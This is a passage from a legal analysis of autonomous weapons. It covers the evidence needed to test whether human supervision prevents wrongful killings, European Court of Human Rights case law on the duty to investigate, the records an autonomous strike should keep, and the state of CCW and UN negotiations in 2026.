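The useful experiment would compare people choosing targets themselves, people supervising a machine, and the machine alone, all with the same sensors and the same rules on whom they may attack. Armies could run it with actors, inert weapons and recorded scenes, so that researchers know who the civilians are. The researchers would vary the amount of jamming, the number of simultaneous alerts and the share of civilians in the area. They should split the supervisors into those who must approve each attack and those who can only veto it.

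Researchers testing whether human supervisors prevent wrongful killings would have to count how many civilians and surrendering fighters were attacked, and how many soldiers were lost because someone hesitated. The software's errors should be as rare in the test as they would be in service, because an operator who expects an error every few minutes will stay unusually alert.

Such a trial would have to be large. If one arrangement wrongly attacked 2% of the civilians it encountered and another 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 encounters with civilians under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need that many again for each level of jamming they wanted to test separately. The West Point experiment's main finding about the cadets rests on 20 errors.

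Casualty records from real wars are a poor substitute because armies mostly keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. A low death toll may reflect where armies used the weapons. Nobody has published a comparison that meets these conditions, so neither Trabucco and Heller's optimism nor their critics' faith in supervision has been shown to be right for combat among civilians.

### If the machine does better alone

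If such a trial found that weapons killed more civilians with human supervisors than without them, the result would undercut Human Rights Watch's forecast about what machines can do. Article 57's duty to choose the less harmful means might also then favor removing the operator, if doing so did not reduce military effectiveness.

A trial of whether human supervisors prevent wrongful killings would not refute arguments from dignity, and Shany and Shereshevsky explicitly take no position on whether machines will outperform people. They would object to a trial that counted only wrongful killings, because it would miss cases like the half-dressed soldier whom Orwell spared. A fair trial could record such cases, but it could not determine how many civilian lives they are worth.

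If human supervision led to more wrongful killings, Lieblich and Benvenisti could still argue that the law requires considering each person individually, but they would have to explain why people should bear a higher risk of death for the sake of a better procedure. The law-enforcement rules would be easier to defend because they require arrest where possible, and an autonomous gun cannot arrest anyone, even if it never mistakes a shepherd for a rebel.

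Even if operators proved poor at judging single targets, there would still be a good reason for someone to be able to switch the whole system off. Soldiers make different mistakes, but a hundred guns running the same software may all make the same mistake at once, a danger Albergotti raises. An officer who is no better than the software at recognising rifles could still notice that it has fired at three funerals and shut it down before it fires at another.

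## The duty to investigate killings and to identify who is responsible

If an autonomous gun at an army base kills a shepherd, human rights law entitles his family to know why it fired and who is responsible. A state must investigate when its forces kill someone, and failing to do so violates the right to life even if the killing itself was lawful. Some lawyers argue that this duty requires human control, because they think investigators need a person's decision to examine.

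### What an investigation must achieve

In *McKerr v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights set out what the duty involves. In November 1982, police in Northern Ireland fired more than a hundred rounds at a car and killed Gervaise McKerr and two other unarmed men. The Court decided only whether the United Kingdom had investigated the shooting properly, not whether the shooting was justified.

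The authorities must start an investigation without waiting for the family to complain. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, both formally and in practice. They must act promptly, secure the evidence, involve the family and allow some public scrutiny. The investigation must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified and leading to the punishment of those responsible. It can satisfy the duty without finding a culprit, provided it was a proper attempt.

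Britain failed this test. Police officers had investigated their own colleagues, and a senior officer had told the suspects to hide that they belonged to Special Branch, the police intelligence section. A court acquitted three officers, but the European Court of Human Rights thought their trial could not settle wider concerns about police tactics and concealed evidence.

The duty to investigate continues in wartime. In *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which concerned deaths in occupied Basra, the European Court of Human Rights said it would apply the duty "realistically", allowing for danger and delay. The court still found that Britain's military police lacked independence, because commanders generally decided whether to call them in and could ask them to close a case.

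One of the dead in Basra was a boy who drowned after British soldiers allegedly beat him and forced him into the water. Britain admitted liability, apologised and paid his father £115,000. The European Court of Human Rights still found that Britain had violated its duty to investigate, because nobody had independently examined the state's wider responsibility, including the soldiers' instructions, training and supervision.

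The decision in *Jaloud*, the Dutch checkpoint case, depended on missing records. A Dutch court had accepted that the officer mistook friendly fire for an attack, but it never considered whether he fired more shots than necessary. Its file did not include statements about how many rounds each Iraqi guard had fired. The investigators had also lost the bullet fragments, and for more than six hours the officer could have agreed on a story with other witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights made allowances for conditions in Iraq but did not accept that these failings were inevitable.

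### The Kunduz airstrike

On 4 September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The bombs killed Abdul Hanan's two sons. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Germany had investigated adequately. In *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, Mehta (2021) called that finding unconvincing.

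The German investigation depended on what the colonel had believed. He had an informant's assurance, checked in at least seven calls, that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. The aircraft's infrared images showed people only as dots of heat. The prosecutor interviewed the colonel and the soldiers with him, compared their accounts with the radio recordings and thermal images, and concluded that the colonel had been convinced no civilians were there. About fifty people had probably been killed or injured. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Germany could not establish the exact number or status of the victims, and noted that the number of civilian victims did not affect the colonel's criminal liability.

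If an officer had instead launched an autonomous munition to find and destroy hijacked tankers somewhere in the district, a prosecutor could ask why the officer chose that area and type of target. But the German investigation was decided by what the officer in that case believed about the people around the two tankers, and with the autonomous munition nobody would have held any belief about them.

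### The narrower duty in humanitarian law

Humanitarian law also requires investigations, but mainly when there is reason to suspect a war crime. In the Kunduz case, the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had this duty under customary law because its soldiers might have committed a war crime. Human rights law requires an investigation whenever state forces may have killed someone unlawfully, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. If the gun misclassifies the shepherd's stick as a rifle and the officer acted in good faith, humanitarian law may require little more than a report to a commander.

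France, Norway and the United Kingdom argued in the same case that humanitarian law should also determine what an investigation in war must include. The United Kingdom added that the treaty on civil wars has no broad requirement that investigations be transparent or involve the family. The judges saw no conflict between the two bodies of law and applied their usual standards, with allowances for the fighting. They thought commanders could take part in some investigations of their subordinates, but said that the colonel should have had no part in investigating his own order.

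Under the Minnesota Protocol, a set of UN guidelines revised in 2016, the level of investigation depends on what is suspected. If an attack appears to have caused casualties, the army should establish the facts, including how accurate the targeting was. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must investigate fully and prosecute those responsible. Other suspected violations call for at least some further inquiry. The Protocol is not a treaty. A commentary published on Just Security, a law and policy site, criticized it for giving "short shrift to the realities of conflict".

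The first step would be especially useful for autonomous weapons. An army that examines only suspicious deaths will not learn how often its software is wrong, because many of the people it kills by mistake will appear as fighters in its own reports.

### Records of an autonomous strike

In the Basra cases, the Court wanted independent investigators to question the soldiers as soon as possible, because so much depended on what they had seen. Investigators cannot question an autonomous weapon, so they have to get much of this evidence from its records. The Court has never had to list the records an army must keep of an autonomous strike, but the existing duty to investigate implies most of them.

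| Record | Question it helps to answer | Who should be able to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile, area, hours and other limits | Was the launch reasonable, given what the officer knew? | The officer who approved the settings |
| Raw sensor data and the software's classifications | What did the sensors detect, and why did it match the profile? | An engineer independent of the unit and the manufacturer |
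| Exact software version and earlier test results | Could the army have foreseen this error? | The people who tested and approved the weapon |
| Alerts, with the time each one reached a screen | Did anyone have a real chance to stop the attack? | The operator, and whoever set the operator's workload |
| Human commands, including any that never arrived | Who intervened, and with what effect? | The operator and the commander |
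| Number and timing of shots | Did the firing stop as soon as it could? | The independent engineer |

The last row comes from *Jaloud*. A gun that fires one burst at the shepherd and another after he has fallen needs two justifications.

A strike by a loitering munition is also harder to investigate because the weapon destroys its own memory when it explodes. If jamming has cut the link, the army may have no record of the last few minutes, which matter most. The Court has criticised states for losing or withholding evidence, but it has not said that armies must build weapons that create it. Ordinary rifles keep no records either, but a soldier who fires one can usually be a witness, so an army that replaces the soldier has a much stronger reason to install a recorder.

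Independence matters for software too. If only the manufacturer can read the records, the company will in effect be investigating its own product.

### Whether somebody must have made the decision

Brehm argues that people must stay involved enough in algorithmic targeting to explain the reasoning behind particular decisions. Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control would create an accountability gap that violates the right to a remedy. The gap would arise because operators often could not foresee what the weapon would do, and punishing a machine would make little sense.

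The case law gives this argument some support. *McKerr* requires investigations that can lead to those responsible being identified and punished. The central question in that case was whether the officers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they were in danger. If software selected the target, there may be no such human belief for a court to assess.

A state remains responsible for its weapons, whoever or whatever selected the target, because its officials bought the weapon, approved its software and switched it on. In *Ergi*, the Court found Turkey in violation of the Convention because the ambush had been badly planned, even though the Court did not know whose bullet had killed the victim. In the Kunduz case, France and the United Kingdom warned in their arguments on jurisdiction against confusing individual criminal responsibility with a state's responsibility under the Convention.

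This reply is convincing as far as the state is concerned. The lack of a human decision might even weaken the state's position, because if nobody believed anything about the shepherd, the state may be unable to plead an honest mistake. A court might instead accept an officer's reasonable confidence in the software as an excuse, but no court has yet had to decide this.

A victim's family may have trouble proving what happened. In *McKerr*, which concerned a police shooting, the European Court of Human Rights said that when only the authorities know the facts, as with a death in custody, they may have to provide a convincing explanation. It declined to apply this rule to the shooting, partly because another court was still considering the evidence. Lawyers could argue that an autonomous strike is closer to a death in custody, since the army controls the sensor data, the software and the settings.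 This would extend the existing rule, but the extension is sensible because an army could otherwise benefit from having kept no records.

### Individual guilt

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The German prosecutor concluded that the colonel at Kunduz had not committed a war crime because he did not intend to cause excessive civilian casualties. The prosecutor also ruled out ordinary criminal offences, because the strike had been lawful under humanitarian law. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon carefully could make both arguments, even if the weapon then kills civilians.

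Human Rights Watch considers whether command responsibility could fill the gap. Under this doctrine, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch concludes that the doctrine is poorly suited to autonomous weapons, since an operator may be unable to predict what the weapon will do and cannot punish it. That is right, but the comparison is also flawed because a weapon is not a subordinate. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon is directly responsible for that use, as with a mortar.

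It is harder to determine how much the officer must have known. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, intent normally covers consequences that a person knows will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the farmland example, the drone had a 2% chance of mistaking each of 50 civilian vehicles for a tank. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 64% in one flight and more than 99% over five. An officer who has seen those figures can hardly claim that a mistake within five flights was unexpected. But knowing that some farmer will probably die is different from choosing to attack farmers, and courts have not settled whether such statistical knowledge amounts to intent.

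Good records could therefore make prosecutions easier by proving what the officer knew. They could also show that many people each contributed a little. For example, an engineer might have accepted a weak test result, a commander might have chosen a loose setting, and an operator might have had three screens to watch. If none of them committed a crime, the inquiry into instructions, training and supervision that the Court demanded in *Al-Skeini* would matter more to the family than a trial.

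Engineers and manufacturers may be even harder to hold responsible. Robert Sparrow, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, compared blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison excuses too much when a company knows its product's error rate and sells it anyway. American law protects military contractors from many lawsuits, but Human Rights Watch notes that one of these protections, for design defects, applies only if the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. Another protection, for harm to people against whom the military has directed force, has no such condition.

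### Logs instead of a decision

Some evidence from machines is better than human testimony. The German prosecutor valued the radio recordings and thermal images from Kunduz because nobody could have tampered with them. On the *Vincennes*, the recorded data contradicted the crew's reports.

If investigators have the same version of the software and the complete sensor data, they can also run the attack again, which they could not do with a soldier. They can remove the shepherd's stick from the images, or make him walk more slowly, and see whether the gun still identifies him as a target. Human Rights Watch describes deep-learning systems as "black boxes" whose steps nobody can currently document. A rerun would not fully reveal those steps, but it could show which details changed the result. It would work less well if the software had changed itself during the operation, and the army would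 then need to have saved each version.

Having people make the decision does not guarantee a good explanation either. According to published accounts, people approved the strike on the school in Minab, but almost nine months later the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

Whether a weapon's log can replace a human decision depends on why the law requires that decision. If the combat rules allow an officer to decide at launch, the settings and sensor data may show that the decision was reasonable and that the weapon followed it. A complete log could then support a proper investigation even if nobody approved the individual shot. If the law requires a person to judge the threat posed by the specific individual targeted, the log can show only that nobody made that judgment. For example, the software's record of a 93% match with a target profile does not explain why killing that individual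 was necessary.

The duty to investigate gives armies a strong reason to keep records and to have people who can interpret them, but it does not by itself require a person to decide on each shot. That requirement has to come from the rules on killing, which investigators then apply.

### What the family can find out

Even good records are of little use to a family that never learns what they contain. In *McKerr*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states need not automatically publish police reports and other sensitive material. But it criticised Britain for publishing no findings from the later police inquiry and giving no reasons for its decision not to prosecute officers for obstruction. An army could reasonably keep a gun's exact detection range secret, since rebels would use that information. It could still let an independent engineer with security clearance examine the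 data, and it could tell the family what went wrong and who had approved the settings.

Killings are harder to investigate on foreign territory. At Kunduz, local people removed the bodies within hours, and German soldiers inspecting the site came under fire although about a hundred Afghan troops were protecting them. German prosecutors had no power to investigate in Afghanistan without international legal assistance. These difficulties would be a weaker excuse for an inadequate investigation after an autonomous strike, because the software, settings and any transmitted data may all be on a server in the investigating state. Investigators would still need local witnesses to learn whether the person killed was a fighter.

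A family abroad may be able to complain about the investigation even if the treaty does not cover the killing. In the Kunduz case, the European Court of Human Rights found a sufficient link with Germany because Germany alone could prosecute its soldiers and had a legal duty to investigate. It did not decide whether the airstrike itself fell within German jurisdiction. If the Court finds that a state investigated badly, it can award the family money, as it did in *Jaloud*, where the dead man's father received €25,000 for the failed investigation alone. But the Court will not rule on whether the killing was lawful if the family can complain only about the investigation.

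The type of conflict also affects the family's chances. In a civil war at home, the family is within the state's jurisdiction and its prosecutors can visit the site, so the main danger is that the prosecutors will protect the army. In a war between states, the family may have to ask the enemy's prosecutors for help. Humanitarian law requires states to prosecute the most serious violations and, under Additional Protocol I, to pay compensation where appropriate, but it gives the family no court to complain to. If a rebel drone killed the shepherd, the family could not bring a case against the rebels in the European Court, only against the government for failing to protect him or to investigate his death.

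## What states have accepted and what they still dispute

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon, or to be ready to stop it. Governments have discussed such a rule in Geneva since 2014. They agree that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed on what anyone must do while a weapon is operating. Their Geneva texts rarely mention human rights law.

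### The Geneva convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Examples include the 1996 rules on mines and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used such weapons. The laser ban had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks.

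The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The convention is part of humanitarian law and originally covered international armed conflicts. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for states that accept the amendment. Neither version covers an autonomous gun used in peacetime at a border or prison.

In 2013 the parties called for the first informal meeting of experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which all parties may attend.

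### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", because people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. A third is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with applicable international law, in particular humanitarian law. The principle allows this interaction to take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle.

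Most of the other principles concern matters such as legal reviews, safeguards against theft and hacking, and peaceful uses of the technology. One is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.

The reference to various stages is consistent with the view of the military lawyers who think people can make every necessary judgement before launch. An army could cite its testing, its target profiles and the officer who switched the weapon on as evidence of human judgement. "Applicable international law" leaves room for human rights law, but the principles do not mention it. The principles are also political commitments. States remain bound by any existing law the principles restate, but a state breaks no treaty by ignoring the parts that go further.

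### The elements agreed in September 2026

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their chair, Dutch Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

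On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with agreed "elements of an instrument". Many who wanted more were unhappy with it. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes a few delegations introduced at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two countries for weakening the text.

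The group did settle on a description of the weapons, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes. It covers weapons and components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. It excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. In den Bosch explained, in a United Nations transcript from the last day of talks, that people may also choose a specific group, such as a formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if the system itself picks targets from a general category. The drone that searches farmland for anything resembling a tank would count, but it might not if an officer sent it against a column that scouts had already found.

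The rest of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, changed considerably before the group adopted it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Time and area | Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Suitable limits on scale, target types, duration and area |
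| Approval or veto of each attack | No requirement | No agreed requirement |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralise, as far as feasible |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Left for later work, according to France |
| Unpredictable effects | Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as humanitarian law requires | No such ban, according to the ICRC |
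| Human rights law | Not named | Not among the elements the chair listed |

The order of the words in the first row mattered to the negotiators. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group on 1 September to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The United States and Turkey referred to the outcome as "control and human judgment". Read literally, that phrase requires human judgment but does not specify who or what exercises the control. Italy understood the text to mean that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". Under that reading, an officer who sets a gun's limits at dusk and sleeps while it operates could claim to exercise indirect control.

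Before the report was final, Turkey told the group that the phrase sets no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the word "must" only reflects duties a state already has. Turkey's reading does not bind other governments, but it shows that a government could join the consensus believing it was conceding very little.

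Neither the December draft nor the adopted text would require an army to keep someone watching a munition so that it could be deactivated. The draft would have accepted a timer instead of an operator with a stop button, and the adopted text adds a feasibility condition. The limits on time and area come closer to what the ICRC wants, but they contain no numbers, so one state may consider ten minutes a suitable duration and another ten days.

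Panama regretted that the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice and left out ethical considerations. The agreed text also omits two restrictions that the ICRC (2026) had proposed again in a working paper that August: banning the targeting of people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

Campaigners also disputed which measures should be duties. One part of the draft, covering matters such as testing, training and automation bias, listed what states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete those words so that the measures could become requirements.

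Human rights law caused less dispute because few participants pressed the issue. The December draft refers to "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch welcomed similar wording in a later draft as an acknowledgement that other law may apply. It asked for express references to human rights law but said these could wait for negotiations. In den Bosch summarised the adopted text as referring to "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase could include human rights law, but a government that thinks humanitarian law displaces human rights law in combat can accept it without changing its position.

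### Resolutions in New York and at the Human Rights Council

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and its wording is different. Its Austrian-led resolution 78/241 of December 2023 affirmed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Austria and its partners have introduced a new text every year since. The votes below are from the First Committee, where all member states first vote on disarmament matters.

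| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move to negotiations on an instrument |

Support for the resolutions has stayed about the same as their requests have become more ambitious, but the opposition has changed more. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but on 29 October 2026 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting against the new one, while China abstained, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

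General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, but they can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The 152 votes for a text that names human rights law are useful evidence that most governments think it has some bearing on these weapons. The votes do not show that these governments accept a duty to have a person decide on each shot. A government can hold that human rights law applies in war and also that a killing that complies with the combat rules is not arbitrary. The resolution does not settle whether that position is correct, so governments that disagree about it could all vote yes.

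The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, has made the clearest link of any intergovernmental body between human rights and human decisions about force. In resolution 51/22 of October 2022, adopted without a vote, it stressed the importance of human decision-making in the use of force. It asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study how new military technologies could affect human rights and to report in 2025. But the Council cannot create binding law, and the committee's study does not commit any government.

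### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and on the first day Russia blocked the agenda. The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

States made several proposals for what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to negotiate a binding protocol and present a draft within a year, meeting for 25 days in 2027. Another proposal, which Løvold says a clear majority backed, gave the group until 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

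The campaign published its tally under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in New York for negotiations. The two figures measure different things, since the CCW has fewer members than the UN and a government can call for talks without wanting a treaty.

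Løvold describes how, on the last night, the majority first gave up the word "protocol", then any presumption that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three the text contained neither phrase. The talks ended shortly before five on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

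According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the group must draft by consensus an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument must specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons, and how states should carry them out. The group must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028, recommending what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

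The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. JURIST reports that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

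Earlier mandates give some support to the Swiss view. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They now want the instrument itself, but the current mandate uses the same verb, "elaborate", as the 2021 one. Any party can still block both the draft and a recommendation to make it binding.

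The mandate is a less obvious setback for human rights law. It directs the group to humanitarian law, so even a binding protocol might leave open whether the right to life requires a human decision. Such a protocol would also help little at a checkpoint or in an occupied town, where law-enforcement rules often apply.

### Government positions on control and on human rights law in combat

No government in the table below defends weapons entirely free of human control. The governments disagree about who decides what control means and whether there should be a new rule.

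| State | Human control | Human rights law in combat |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Control and human judgement help to uphold humanitarian law; nobody has shown a need for new legal limits | Its military manual treats the law of war as the controlling law on hostilities |
| Russia | Human control is important, but each state should choose its form | Bound by the Covenant, but no longer by the European Convention |
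| China | Has proposed banning a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, nobody can control or stop | Signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it |
| Israel | Existing law is enough, and human judgement can enter at several stages | Denies that the Covenant applies outside its territory |
| United Kingdom | Weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable | Killings in active combat should ordinarily stay outside the European Convention |
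| Austria | "Humans must always remain in control", under a binding protocol | Led the resolution that names human rights law |
| Panama | A protocol with prohibitions and specific regulations | Latin American and Caribbean states called in 2023 for a treaty that also secures compliance with human rights law |

Much of the middle column is policy. The British formula sets out what the government considers acceptable, and the American directive on autonomous weapons is also internal policy. These policies determine what soldiers do, but they do not by themselves create customary law, which forms only when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A state that keeps an operator at the screen because this works better, or because voters prefer it, has not accepted a legal duty to do so.

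Russia's statement comes closer to a legal claim because it calls human control an important element in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law. But it leaves each state to choose what that control involves, which makes the duty hard to break. The American position has a similar effect. Both governments argue that existing law makes a new rule unnecessary, but neither accepts that this law already requires a person to decide when the weapon fires.

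Supporters of a treaty who ask for "legal clarity", as Austria did in September, partly concede that the present law is unclear. They can still argue that a duty already exists, because states often write down rules they already regard as binding. But the 1995 laser protocol created a new prohibition, and opponents can say that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do the same.

The governments that most firmly support the wide reading of human rights law are not the main developers of these weapons. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with different security interests and technological capabilities. The United States, Russia and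 China never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties, and would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way. Such a treaty could still require a person to decide, and could name human rights law as a reason, but it would bind only the armies of the states that joined it.
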